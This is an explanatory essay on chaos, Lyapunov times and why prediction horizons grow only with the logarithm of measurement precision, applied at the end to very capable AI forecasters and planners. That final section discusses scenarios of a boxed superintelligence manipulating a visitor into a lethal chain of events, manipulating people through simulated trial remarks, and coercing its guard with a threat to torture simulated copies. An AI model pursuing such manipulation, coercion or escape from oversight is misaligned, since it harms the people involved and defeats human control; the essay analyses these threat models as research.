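# Predictability horizons in chaotic systems and what they mean for very capable forecasters and planners

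## Chaos, error growth and the terms of the question

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but long forecasts of it fail because small errors in the estimate of its present state grow exponentially. The weather is the standard example. Researchers call the time over which a forecast stays useful the system's prediction horizon. This horizon affects how much any forecaster, however intelligent, could know about the future.

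Long before chaos theory, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic statement of the hope that everything could be predicted. In *Essay on probabilities* (1814), he imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the situation of every body at one instant, and could do the calculation. For such an intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". He did not expect people to reach this point, but he thought astronomy showed them moving towards it. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body and correctly predicted that it would return around the start of 1759. Laplace held that a single molecule of air follows a path as strictly regulated as a planet's, and that the only difference lies in our ignorance.

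Laplace's intellect also has exact data, whereas anyone who takes measurements has only approximate data. Motter and Campbell (2013), in *Chaos at Fifty*, point out that physicists had long assumed, without saying so, that approximate knowledge of the present gives approximate knowledge of the future, and that their success with planets and comets gave them little reason to doubt it. Henri Poincaré (1908) challenged this assumption in *Chance*. He granted that Laplace's infinitely well-informed mind would always win a game of chance, but argued that the rest of us, even if we knew all the laws of nature, would know the starting situation only approximately, and that a small error there may produce an enormous one later. In his example from meteorology, forecasters can see that the air is unstable and that a cyclone will form somewhere, but a tenth of a degree more or less at some point decides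 which districts it will ravage.

So the reply to Laplace does not refute his actual claim. Heninger and Johnson (2023) write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, that even if exact knowledge of the present allowed exact prediction, chaos rules out approximate prediction from approximate knowledge, except over a short time.

### States, trajectories and bounded motion

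The *state* of a system is the full list of numbers that, together with the system's rules, determines what happens next. A pendulum's state has two numbers, its angle and its speed, while a weather model's has millions. Edward Lorenz's *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), which most later work on chaos builds on, treats each state as a point in an abstract space with one dimension per variable. The point moves over time, and its path is called a *trajectory*. Because the rules are deterministic, exactly one trajectory runs through each point. A forecast starts from an estimated point and follows the rules from there, and its error at any moment is the distance between the predicted point and the true one.

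Motion is *bounded* if it stays for ever within some limited region. This condition matters because exponential divergence alone does not make a system chaotic. Two savings accounts that earn the same interest and start one euro apart also drift apart exponentially, but both balances grow along with the gap, so a forecast that starts one per cent wrong stays one per cent wrong. In a bounded system, the error grows while the range of possible states stays fixed. Eventually the error is as large as the system allows, and from then on the forecast resembles the truth no more than a state picked at random would. Motter and Campbell compare the process to a baker kneading dough. The motion stretches any small blob of neighbouring states into a thin filament, which has to fold back on itself to stay within the region.

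Boundedness also gives a reason to expect this behaviour in any system that never settles down. Lorenz argued that a trajectory confined to a limited region must keep coming back very close to states it has already passed through. If small differences stayed small, it would from then on have to shadow its own past, and the motion would more or less repeat. A bounded system whose motion never repeats, and which has no merely temporary features left to die away, must therefore be one in which small differences grow. (The argument does not show how fast they grow. That the growth is exponential is a further property, and the one that defines chaos.)

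Lorenz idealised his own model with a rule simple enough to work by hand, and it shows all of this. The rule starts with a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below one half, the rule doubles it; if it is above one half, the rule doubles it and subtracts the result from 2. The same rule then applies to the new number, and so on. The two runs below start from numbers one thousandth apart.

| Step | Start at 0.370 | Start at 0.371 | Difference |
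|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.370 | 0.371 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.742 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.516 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.960 | 0.968 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.064 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 0.320 | 0.256 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 0.640 | 0.512 | 0.128 |
| 8 | 0.720 | 0.976 | 0.256 |
| 9 | 0.560 | 0.048 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 0.880 | 0.096 | 0.784 |

The difference doubles at every step until the tenth, when another doubling would make it larger than 1, the width of the interval. The rule stretches by doubling and folds by subtracting.

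Nothing in the table is random. Anyone who starts again from exactly 0.370 will get exactly the same column. In a random system, as Motter and Campbell put it, more than one thing can happen next, whereas in a chaotic system only one thing can, and the appearance of randomness comes from the observer's not knowing the state well enough. (They add that the throw of a die, the usual picture of randomness, is strictly speaking deterministic too, at least in classical physics.)

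Complexity is also distinct from chaos. The rule above is chaotic, though it has one variable and fits in a sentence. A chain of a million frictionless springs has a state that nobody could write down in a lifetime, but it is not chaotic, because its motion breaks up into regular oscillations that never disturb one another. Chaos does need some nonlinearity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among its defining features. Roughly, this means that the system's response is not simply proportional to its state. The fold at one half makes the rule above nonlinear. Real systems, such as gases, are often both complex and chaotic. Poincaré reasoned that if one collision multiplies a gas molecule's deviation by some large number A, then n collisions multiply it by A to the power n, and a molecule undergoes a great many collisions every second.

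### How Poincaré and Lorenz met the problem

Poincaré came across chaos in the late 1880s while studying how three bodies move under one another's gravity. Some of the trajectories folded back on themselves in such a tangle that he declined to draw them. According to Motter and Campbell, many of his contemporaries dismissed such results as pathologies, and the subject became widely studied only after computers arrived, most of a century later.

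Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to test whether linear statistical formulas could forecast the weather as well as simulation could, as some of his colleagues believed. He tested them on an artificial atmosphere of twelve variables. *The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961* (Lewis and Lakshmivarahan, 2024) dates the following incident to 1959. To look at one stretch of simulated weather more closely, Lorenz stopped the machine, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted it. An hour later the computer had simulated about two months of weather, and the new numbers looked nothing like those from the original run.

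Lorenz suspected a weak vacuum tube, but the cause was the printout, which gave three decimal places where the computer's memory held six. According to the American Physical Society, one of the stored values was .506127, and Lorenz had typed .506. He recalled that the differences between the two runs then doubled about every four days, until all resemblance disappeared sometime in the second month. These figures are consistent, since an error of 0.000127 needs about twelve doublings to reach the size of the number itself, which would take about 48 days.

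At a symposium in Tokyo in 1960, Lorenz mentioned the result only when a questioner asked about it, and at least some of the audience were not persuaded. He looked for a simpler model that behaved the same way. In 1961 he visited Barry Saltzman, who was simulating a layer of fluid heated from below with seven variables and had one run that never settled down. Four of the variables soon died away in that run. Lorenz ran the other three on his own computer, where they kept varying irregularly and showed the same sensitivity to small changes, but Saltzman thought it "a quirk, nothing important".

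Those three variables became the model of the 1963 paper. It concluded that, for an atmosphere that never repeats itself, predicting the sufficiently distant future "is impossible by any method" unless the present is known exactly. Lorenz questioned whether the result applied to the real atmosphere, which people do not usually regard as either finite or deterministic. He also did not commit to how distant "sufficiently distant" was, saying it could be a few days or a few centuries. The phrase "butterfly effect" came later, from the title of a talk he gave in 1972.

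### The quantities that decide how far a forecast reaches

The *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical states separate. A system with several variables has several such rates, because errors can grow in one direction while they shrink in another. The largest soon dominates, and "the Lyapunov exponent" usually means that one. The *Lyapunov time*, 1/λ, is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. In the rule worked out above, errors double at each step, so λ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69 per step, and the Lyapunov time is about 1.44 steps.

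The exponent λ is an average, and errors can grow much faster from some starting points than from others, so a system can be easier to forecast at some times than at others. The physicist Tim Palmer (2024) shows this with Lorenz's three-variable model in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. From some states a small ring of uncertainty does not grow at all for a while, and from others it soon spreads so widely that no prediction is possible.

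The *initial error*, δ, is the difference between the true state and the forecaster's estimate of it when the forecast starts. The *tolerance*, Δ, is the largest error at which the forecast is still useful, which depends on how the forecast will be used. The *prediction horizon*, T, is the time at which the error reaches the tolerance, roughly (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ). In the table, the initial error is 0.001, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the horizon falls between the sixth and seventh steps.

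*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of a predictability horizon to the British mathematician James Lighthill, who in 1986 apologised for having misled the educated public about the determinism of systems that obey Newton's laws. Strictly speaking, these systems are still deterministic, and the mistake was to infer that they must therefore be predictable.

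Some things can still be predicted past the horizon. Poincaré's example was the manager of a life insurance company, who doesn't know when any particular customer will die but can still pay his shareholders a dividend. A *baseline forecast* is one made from long-run frequencies alone, such as the average weather for the date. It is the standard that a detailed forecast has to beat, though a detailed forecast can do worse. Under the rule in the table, almost every starting number leads in the long run to a sequence that visits all parts of the interval equally often, so always guessing 0.5 gives an average error of 0.25. Calculating past the horizon gives what is in effect a random number from the same interval, with an average error of about 0.33. Heninger and Johnson report the same pattern for the weather, where after about ten days a simulation is a worse guide than historical climate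 data.

All this depends on the errors growing exponentially, and many errors don't. Poincaré gives an example of slower growth. Suppose an astronomer's figure for the daily motion of a minor planet is wrong by a thousandth of a second of arc (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). The error in the planet's position grows by the same amount each day, reaching one second after three years, one degree after ten thousand years, and a full circle after three or four million. If an error of a thousandth of a second instead doubled every day, it would reach one second in 10 days, one degree in 22, and a full circle in about 30.

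Better instruments widen the gap between the two cases. If the astronomer measures a thousand times more precisely, the steadily growing error takes a thousand times as long to reach one degree, or ten million years. The error that doubles daily takes only ten days longer, because ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand. Astronomers in Laplace's time dealt mostly with steadily growing errors, at least over the time spans they cared about, which may be why his confidence seemed so reasonable.

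Nobody in the debate over very capable forecasters and planners disputes that errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. The disagreement is over how much of what such an agent can achieve depends on predicting far ahead. Heninger and Johnson infer a limit on prediction, and so on the usefulness of intelligence, that no amount of cognitive ability can overcome. Others expect an agent that keeps measuring and correcting to have little need for long forecasts. Even AI Impacts, which published Heninger and Johnson's essay, acknowledges in its wiki that it might be possible to control people even if nobody can predict them.

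## Why the prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of precision

The formula for the prediction horizon, T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ), follows from the exponential growth of small measurement errors. Because of the logarithm, the precision a forecaster needs when measuring a chaotic system grows exponentially with the length of the horizon.

### From exponential growth to a logarithm

While two states lie close together, the system's rules act on the gap between them almost proportionally, so that a gap twice as wide also grows twice as fast. Over any short period, then, the system multiplies a small gap by some factor that does not depend on the gap's size. Over the next period it multiplies the result again, and so on. In terms of the Lyapunov exponent λ, an initial error δ grows in time t to

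δ(t) = δe^(λt)

At the horizon T, the error equals the tolerance Δ:

δe^(λT) = Δ

Dividing both sides by δ leaves e^(λT) = Δ/δ. The natural logarithm of both sides is λT = ln(Δ/δ), and dividing by λ gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

In *Predictability in the large*, a 1996 study of forecasting in turbulent fluids, Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues call this a rough estimate that applies while the error and the tolerance are both small.

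If the forecaster now measures ten times more precisely, the ratio Δ/δ becomes ten times larger. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the horizon grows by ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3 Lyapunov times. Each further tenfold improvement adds the same amount.

Solving the formula for δ gives the precision that a desired horizon requires: δ = Δe^(−λT). To double the horizon, the forecaster has to square the ratio of tolerance to error, Δ/δ. If a one-week horizon requires an error a hundred times smaller than the tolerance, a two-week horizon requires an error ten thousand times smaller than the tolerance, and a four-week horizon requires an error a hundred million times smaller.

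Raising the error tolerance tenfold also extends the horizon by 2.3 Lyapunov times, though this stops working once the tolerance is as large as the system's full range of variation. Because the horizon depends so weakly on both the tolerance and the initial precision, it looks like a property of the system, much like the Lyapunov exponent. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* draws this conclusion from the formula, then warns that the formula is naive for many real systems.

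According to a common rule of thumb, which Angelidis and colleagues repeat, nobody can make meaningful predictions beyond two or three Lyapunov times. By the formula, a horizon that short means an initial error only 7 to 20 times smaller than the tolerance, so the rule applies to forecasters with mediocre data. An error a billion times smaller than the tolerance gives a horizon of nearly 21 Lyapunov times.

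### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Pinball is a traditional teaching example in this field. The textbook ChaosBook uses it to introduce most of its concepts, and Heninger worked through a simple version for AI Impacts. Three round disks stand in an equilateral triangle on a flat, frictionless board. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. Heninger treats the ball as a point that moves at constant speed and changes direction only when it hits a disk. The player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

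Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit the curved edge at slightly different spots, where the directions the surface faces differ by an angle of at least d/R. Each ball leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so their paths diverge by twice that difference, or at least 2d/R. When the balls reach the next disk, they are at least 2L/R times d apart. With Heninger's measurements, 2L/R is 2 × 5 / 2 = 5, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

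An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, therefore grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in 12 bounces. It reaches 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of the next disk would miss it. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path between the disks for more than 12 bounces, though skilled players largely avoid this problem by keeping the ball elsewhere on the board.

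Heninger's factor of five is somewhat low, because a glancing hit spreads the paths more than a head-on one does, and because he leaves out the distance d by which the two paths already differ at the bounce. Adding d raises the minimum factor from five to six. With a factor of six, the atom-sized error outgrows the disk's radius after about 11 bounces.

If each bounce multiplies the error by five, a thousandfold better measurement extends the prediction horizon by ln(1000)/ln(5), or about 4.3, bounces. The table repeats this calculation for a wide range of starting errors.

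| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ m (a millimetre) | 1.9 |
| 10⁻⁶ m (a thousandth of a millimetre) | 6.2 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m (an atom) | 11.9 |
| 10⁻¹³ m (a thousandth of an atom) | 16.2 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ m | 21.9 |
| 10⁻³⁵ m (the Planck length) | 47.6 |

The last row uses the Planck length, the scale below which many physicists doubt that distance has any physical meaning. Even if a forecaster knew the ball's position that precisely, the forecast would still fail before the 48th bounce.

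### What quantum mechanics allows

Heninger stops at the size of an atom because he thinks nothing better is possible even in principle. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more precisely an object's position is fixed, the less precisely its momentum can be. He argues that measuring the ball's position more precisely would therefore make its velocity less certain, and the forecaster would lose track of the ball after a similar number of bounces.

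This seems to be wrong by a wide margin for something as heavy as a pinball. The uncertainty principle requires the product of the uncertainties in position and momentum to be at least ħ/2, where ħ is about 10⁻³⁴ kg·m²/s. A pinball weighs roughly 80 grams, so fixing its position to within an atom's width leaves its sideways speed uncertain by about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ metres per second. At 1 metre per second, the ball crosses the 5 cm gap in a twentieth of a second. In that time, the uncertain speed moves it about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ m to one side, which is hundreds of trillions of times less than the width of an atom. The position could therefore be measured far more precisely before the uncertainty in velocity started to matter.

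Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated the best compromise between precision in position and precision in velocity for two colliding balls. In an ordinary game of billiards, with 160-gram balls that travel a metre between collisions at a metre per second, the point of impact is uncertain by at least 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ m. They find that this uncertainty grows to the radius of a ball in 8 collisions.

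They do not discuss pinball, so the following calculation uses their formula but is not their result. For a single ball of mass m and speed v that crosses a gap L and hits a fixed disk, the smallest possible uncertainty in the point of impact is √(2ħL/mv). For an 80-gram ball moving at 1 metre per second across a 5 cm gap, this is about 1.15 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, nearly nine million times smaller than an atom. If the error grows fivefold per bounce, it reaches the radius of a disk after just under 22 bounces. The uncertainty principle therefore limits prediction to 21 or 22 bounces, whereas Heninger gives a limit of 12. If the error grows sixfold per bounce, the limit is just under 20. The exact mass hardly matters, since a ball a hundred times heavier would be predictable for only 1.4 more bounces.

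Heninger's slip barely affects his conclusion, because nearly nine million times more precision doesn't even double the horizon. Heat, which keeps the atoms of the ball and the disks in constant motion, and manufacturing imperfections may also bring the true horizon closer to his figure of 12. He mentions both but does not calculate how much either would shorten it.

In *Indeterminism and classical mechanics*, the mathematician Alexander Givental (2026) gets the same scale by a different method. He divides the quantum uncertainty equally between position and momentum and arrives at 10⁻¹⁷ m. He also argues that the size of atoms need not set the limit, because the centre of mass of a large object is an average over about 10²⁴ atoms. Averaging N independent errors reduces the error by a factor of √N, which here is about a trillion.

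Even a full quantum simulation could not predict exactly where the ball will go. Quantum mechanics represents the ball's position with a wave packet, a small concentrated wave. Heninger argues in an appendix that the packet's centre follows the ordinary path while its width grows at the ordinary Lyapunov rate. He thinks this is obvious, as do others he knows in the field, but he had trouble finding a published proof. Once the packet has spread across the board, the theory gives only probabilities for where the ball will turn up.

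Reducing the initial error below even the quantum scale extends the prediction horizon surprisingly little. In Palmer's *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025), an error of one Planck length makes a billiard ball's direction completely uncertain after 16 collisions. Albrecht and Phillips start with an error more than a billion billion times larger and get 8 collisions.

### Fast systems and slow ones

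Each extra digit of precision adds 2.3 Lyapunov times, but a Lyapunov time can be anything from a tiny fraction of a second to millions of years. The best-known slow case is the inner solar system, whose Lyapunov time Jacques Laskar estimated at about 5 million years in a 1989 numerical experiment. *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (2023) builds on his work by studying the whole set of Lyapunov exponents.

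Over a century, an error with that Lyapunov time grows by only 0.002 per cent, so chaos is irrelevant to planning a space mission or predicting an eclipse. Errors that grow steadily, like the one in Poincaré's minor planet, matter far more on that scale. Over longer periods, exponential growth dominates. By the formula, an error of one metre in the Earth's position today would grow to the Earth's distance from the Sun, 150 million km, in about 130 million years. Knowing the position to a millimetre would add about 35 million years, and knowing it to the Planck length would extend the horizon to about 530 million years. The solar system is about 4.6 billion years old, or 920 Lyapunov times. A forecast that long would need roughly 400 correct digits, but the Earth's distance from the Sun is only 46 powers of ten greater than the Planck length.

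The forecaster loses track of where a planet is in its orbit, but the orbit itself may stay much the same for a very long time. This unpredictability does not mean that the planets are about to fly apart. Laskar has suggested that a planetary system at any stage of its life should be stable for about as long as it has already existed.

Givental supposes, as a plausible figure rather than a measured one, that an error of 1,000 km in an asteroid's position grows to the Earth–Sun distance in ten years. The error has then grown by five powers of ten. An error of one Planck length would have to grow by 46 powers of ten to reach the same distance, which takes 9.2 times as long, or 92 years. The most precise position that physics could conceivably allow thus gives a horizon only about nine times as long as a position known to within 1,000 km.

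Air molecules are at the other extreme. By Givental's estimate, each one collides about five billion times a second, and each collision multiplies an error at least tenfold.

| System | Time added by one more decimal digit of precision |
|---|---|
| A molecule of air (Givental's cautious estimate) | 0.0000000002 seconds |
| Pinball at 1 metre per second | 0.07 seconds |
| An asteroid (Givental's illustration) | 2 years |
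| The inner planets | 11.5 million years |

Whether the logarithmic law limits anybody therefore depends on how the Lyapunov time compares with the period they care about.

### Counting the loss in bits

Lorenz's doubling rule shows how a forecaster loses information as the error grows. In binary, the starting number is a string of zeros and ones after the point. Doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and the leading digit drops off. (If the number is above one half, the fold also swaps the remaining zeros and ones, but this loses no information.) An initial error of one thousandth means that about ten binary digits are correct, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. After ten steps they have all dropped off, and the number depends on digits the forecaster never knew. The forecaster therefore loses one bit per step. In general, a forecaster loses λ/ln(2) bits per unit of time for a single direction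 of growth, which is at least 2.3 bits per bounce in Heninger's pinball and one bit every 3.5 million years for the inner planets.

In a system with several variables, errors may grow in many directions at once, and each of these uses up digits of its own. The total rate is the system's *Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy*. Aurell and colleagues describe it as the bandwidth an observer needs in order to record the motion and reproduce it faithfully later. Their informal argument is that the observer needs new information only because errors grow, and so needs it at the rate at which they grow. This leads to *Pesin's formula*, which holds for a large class of systems:

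entropy = the sum of all positive Lyapunov exponents

Directions in which errors shrink contribute nothing.

The horizon depends on the largest exponent, not on the entropy. Two independent copies of the doubling rule, run side by side, use up two bits per step in total, but a forecaster who measures both to the same precision also starts with twice as many digits, so each copy stays predictable for as long as it would alone. The sum of the positive exponents determines how much new measurement is needed to keep following a system after the initial digits run out.

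### Rounding and faulty rules

So far the only error considered has been in the starting state. Computers also round numbers as they calculate, and each rounded result is in effect a new starting state with a small error.

Angelidis and colleagues measured how the prediction horizon grows with precision in the *logistic map*, which replaces a number x between 0 and 1 by 4x(1 − x) and has the same Lyapunov exponent as the doubling rule. Each extra decimal digit in the calculation should add log₂(10), or about 3.32, reliable steps. With an error tolerance of one hundredth, they got 1,656 reliable steps from 500 digits, 3,320 from 1,000 digits and 14,950 from 4,500 digits, all within a few steps of the prediction.

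They also tested an exact formula for the logistic map's state after any number of steps, which very few chaotic systems have. The formula lets a computer calculate step 1,000 without working through the 999 before it, but with 500 digits it gave 1,659 reliable steps, only three more than before. It multiplies an angle by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of steps, so it multiplies the rounding error in that angle by 2ⁿ as well.

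Exact arithmetic did remove the problem. The doubling rule leaves a fraction's denominator unchanged, so a computer that stores whole numbers never has to round. A simple conversion then turns the results into values of the logistic map. However, every fraction eventually enters a repeating cycle, which is 31,250 steps long for a starting number with seven decimal places.

The paper expresses hope that such methods will help people forecast prices in chaotic economic models. That seems optimistic for real prices, because exact arithmetic removes the rounding error but not the error in the starting state. Digits are also much easier to compute than to measure. On the computer used for the paper, 10,000 steps took about one second with 4,000 digits and seven seconds with 15,000, while no instrument measures anything to even a hundred digits.

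Forecasts can also fail because of model error, where the forecaster's rules differ slightly from the real ones. Givental simulated a ball on a square table 4 metres wide with a round obstacle of radius 1 metre in the middle, then ran the simulation again from exactly the same start with the obstacle's radius 10⁻³⁵ m larger. The two paths visibly separated between the 29th and 30th bounces off the obstacle, within nine seconds for a ball moving at 20 metres per second.

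Gross (2026), in *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models*, reviews how the two kinds of error combine. Suppose that at each step the system multiplies existing errors by a factor G, greater than 1, and that the faulty rules add a fresh error of up to ε. After n steps the initial error has grown to Gⁿδ. The fresh errors have grown too, the oldest of them the most, and together they come to

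ε(1 + G + G² + … + Gⁿ⁻¹) ≈ Gⁿ × ε/(G − 1)

for large n. The total is therefore about Gⁿ times (δ + cε), where c = 1/(G − 1). From here the derivation runs as before and gives

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/(δ + cε))

So a forecaster with slightly wrong rules does about as well as one with perfect rules and a somewhat worse measurement. For the doubling rule, G is 2 and c is 1. In a simulation with short time steps, errors grow little at each step, and c can range from about 10 to 1,000. Gross trained forecasting programs on several simulated chaotic systems. In the system he examined most closely, the horizon grew with the logarithm of the programs' accuracy, as the formula predicts, until both levelled off at the precision with which he had computed the training data.

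The horizon lengthens much faster with precision if errors do not grow by themselves. When G is 1, the new errors from each step add up, so rules that are ten times more accurate give a horizon about ten times longer. If those errors are also random and partly cancel, the same improvement makes the horizon a hundred times longer. When G is less than 1, old errors fade as new ones arrive, so the total never exceeds a fixed size and the horizon may have no end.

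### How a noise floor caps the horizon

A noise floor puts an upper limit on the prediction horizon of a chaotic system. The formula alone sets no such limit, so without noise a forecaster could in principle extend the horizon as far as they liked, though slowly, by improving their instruments and rules.

Part of the floor comes from disturbances that continue after the forecast starts. They enter the formula in the same place as ε, the fresh error per step. A forecaster can learn better rules but can't learn a disturbance that hasn't happened yet. Suppose that, under the doubling rule with a tolerance of 0.1, something nudges the number by up to a millionth at every step.

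| Initial error | Horizon without nudges | Horizon with nudges |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6.6 steps | 6.6 steps |
| 10⁻⁶ | 16.6 steps | 15.6 steps |
| 10⁻⁹ | 26.6 steps | 16.6 steps |
| 10⁻¹² | 36.5 steps | 16.6 steps |

The nudges make no visible difference when the measurement is poor. Once the initial error falls well below a millionth, further precision no longer extends the horizon, which stays at 16.6 steps.

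Even extremely small physical disturbances can matter. Givental recalls a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry, who modelled a fluid as a collection of hard spheres. A forecaster who ignores the gravitational pull of electrons at the edge of the visible universe can predict only several dozen of the spheres' collisions.

Quantum uncertainty limits how small the initial error can be, and this limit varies enormously between systems. For the pinball it is far smaller than an atom. For a nitrogen molecule in air, Albrecht and Phillips put the uncertainty in the point of impact at about 18 times the molecule's radius, so nobody could predict even which molecule it will hit next. Givental, by contrast, cautiously estimates that a Planck-sized error in a gas needs 35 collisions to become visible to the naked eye. Because he models the molecules as classical balls, his figure overestimates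 how long prediction stays possible, yet the 35 collisions still take less than a hundred-millionth of a second.

Givental and Palmer disagree about whether a system has an exact state below the Planck length, where no one can measure it. Givental thinks distances that small have no physical meaning, so the exact trajectory of a chaotic system is undefined and Laplace's picture fails at its first assumption. Palmer assumes that detail below the Planck length is real and constantly spreads to larger scales. On either view, forecasters cannot obtain the missing digits.

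### Errors too large for the formula

Since λ is only an average, the formula can be off for any particular forecast, which is why Aurell and colleagues call it "not quite true" of typical chaotic systems. In Heninger's pinball, a head-on hit multiplies the error by at least 5, and a hit 60 degrees off centre by at least 10. Givental adds that researchers can't determine λ from the growth at any one point, and that they find it by following typical trajectories for a long time.

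The calculation also stops working when the error approaches the size of the system, so the tolerance has to stay well below the full range of the motion. Heninger's 2.4 cm is about the largest tolerance the calculation allows.

A more serious difficulty is that no single λ describes error growth in systems where things happen on many scales at once. A turbulent fluid contains large, slow eddies and small, fast ones. An error in a small eddy grows quickly and soon becomes as large as that eddy allows. It then grows only through larger eddies, which take longer to turn over, so its growth rate falls as it gets bigger.

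To deal with this, Aurell and colleagues introduced the *finite-size Lyapunov exponent*, a growth rate for errors of a given size. The researcher picks an error δ and a larger one Δ, say twice the size, and measures the time T that δ takes to grow to Δ in many pairs of simulations. The exponent is ln(Δ/δ) times the average of 1/T over all the pairs. It equals the ordinary λ for extremely small errors but can be very different for larger ones.

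They found that in strong three-dimensional turbulence, the exponent is inversely proportional to the square of the error. An error twice as large grows at a quarter of the rate, so each doubling takes four times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes one minute, the second takes four, the third 16 and the fourth 64. Their simulations of simplified turbulence models supported this relationship. Errors that follow it grow roughly with the square root of time, far more slowly than exponentially.

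For such systems, putting the ordinary λ into the formula may give an answer that is wrong by a huge factor. Strictly speaking, the largest exponent of the atmosphere belongs to its smallest and fastest motions. Aurell and colleagues note that the wind at a street corner is unpredictable from one moment to the next, while weather forecasts for temperate latitudes reach about ten days. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* points out that the leading exponent may play no role at all when the initial error is not very small.

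The same effect makes very fine measurement less valuable. Removing errors from the large, slow eddies extends the forecast considerably, but removing them from ever smaller eddies adds less time at each step, because errors there grow back so fast. In some idealised flows, the horizon cannot exceed a finite limit, however precise the measurements are.

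## What the limit is said to imply for very capable agents

Better measurements lengthen the prediction horizon of a chaotic system only slowly, no matter who makes them. People who agree on this still draw opposite conclusions about very capable AI. According to the *low-ceiling reading*, long plans need long forecasts, so what an agent can achieve over long periods soon reaches a limit that more intelligence cannot raise. According to the *ample-room reading*, chaos limits little besides detailed forecasting, so a capable enough agent could still far outperform people.

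### Tasks that nobody could do well

Heninger and Johnson make the low-ceiling case about a *superintelligence*, by which they mean an agent with arbitrarily high cognitive ability and unlimited computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Any limit on this agent also limits every weaker one. They ask how much headroom there is above human ability, meaning how far the best possible performance exceeds the best human performance. The headroom may be small because people already do a task almost perfectly, or because the task is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. Heninger and Johnson call the second case a low ceiling.

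The AI Impacts wiki page *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the same two authors, compares three games. Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so extra intelligence adds nothing. Chess leaves plenty of room for extra intelligence to help, and the best computers have played it better than the best humans since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns to the flippers.

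They conclude that intelligence has diminishing returns in any system proven to be chaotic. To do most things well, an agent has to forecast what would follow from each of its options, and under the logarithmic law each equal extension of a forecast takes more resources than the last. Beyond the horizon, the agent can no longer tell in detail how the outcomes of its options differ. They also want to know how steeply skill rises with intelligence below the ceiling set by this horizon, because a shallow slope would mean that an AI slightly more intelligent than people had only a slight advantage over people.

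Heninger and Johnson list several exceptions to this claim. In simple chaotic systems the long-run statistics remain predictable, and a superintelligence might be better than people at working them out. In others the statistics change unpredictably or depend on how the system started, so even a baseline forecast becomes unreliable. Some patterns can survive even then, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small eddies. A superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed, but it could not recover the detail that chaos has made unpredictable.

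The wiki page applies this to a story that circulates among people who worry about AI. A superintelligence confined to a box says something that leads a visitor to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This sets off a series of events that no human could follow and that ends with tiny factories killing everyone. Heninger and Johnson call this kind of plan ridiculous because some event in the chain will depend on something chaotic. They add that they know the story only from conversation and that few people base their views on it.

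Plans with many links are fragile even without chaos. If a plan has twenty links and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the whole plan succeeds about 12 per cent of the time. A link beyond the prediction horizon can be far worse, since the planner has only the baseline frequency to go on. If the plan needs a stranger to do something next month that one person in a thousand would do, the planner can't make the stranger do it by choosing the right tone of voice today. This is a good argument against plans that depend on every link, but an agent that knew about chaos would have no reason to choose such a plan.

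### Simulating a particular person

The limit would matter more if it applied to predicting people. According to AI Impacts, single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some conditions but not others, and when they do, the Lyapunov time is typically less than a second. Heninger and Johnson infer that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original within a second.

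This treats the Lyapunov time as if it were the prediction horizon. If the Lyapunov time were a full second and the copy started with an error a billion times smaller than the tolerance, the copy would stay useful for nearly 21 seconds, which is still far too short to predict how a long conversation will go.

Heninger and Johnson argue that if nobody can simulate a person accurately, an AI could not manipulate that person by testing thousands of opening remarks on a simulation and using whichever worked best. They also think it less likely that an AI could find an image or text that reliably triggers a particular response in a person, as researchers can do with image-recognition software.

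For the same reason, they doubt a threat familiar from thought experiments, in which an AI tells its guard that it is simulating many copies of him in exactly his situation and will torture them unless he obeys. The guard can't rule out being one of the copies. Chaos seems to matter less here than they suggest, because a copy needs to resemble the guard only closely enough to share his doubt on hearing the threat, and doesn't need to keep behaving as he does afterwards.

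How far this applies depends on whether chaos in neurons changes what a person does. An atomic disturbance would have to grow through proteins, then single neurons, then networks, and any level that was not chaotic could average it away. Heninger and Johnson consider the question at least partly unsolved. They find it plausible that no simplified model based on classical physics could capture everything in the brain that matters for behaviour, but acknowledge that practically all neuroscientists believe one could.

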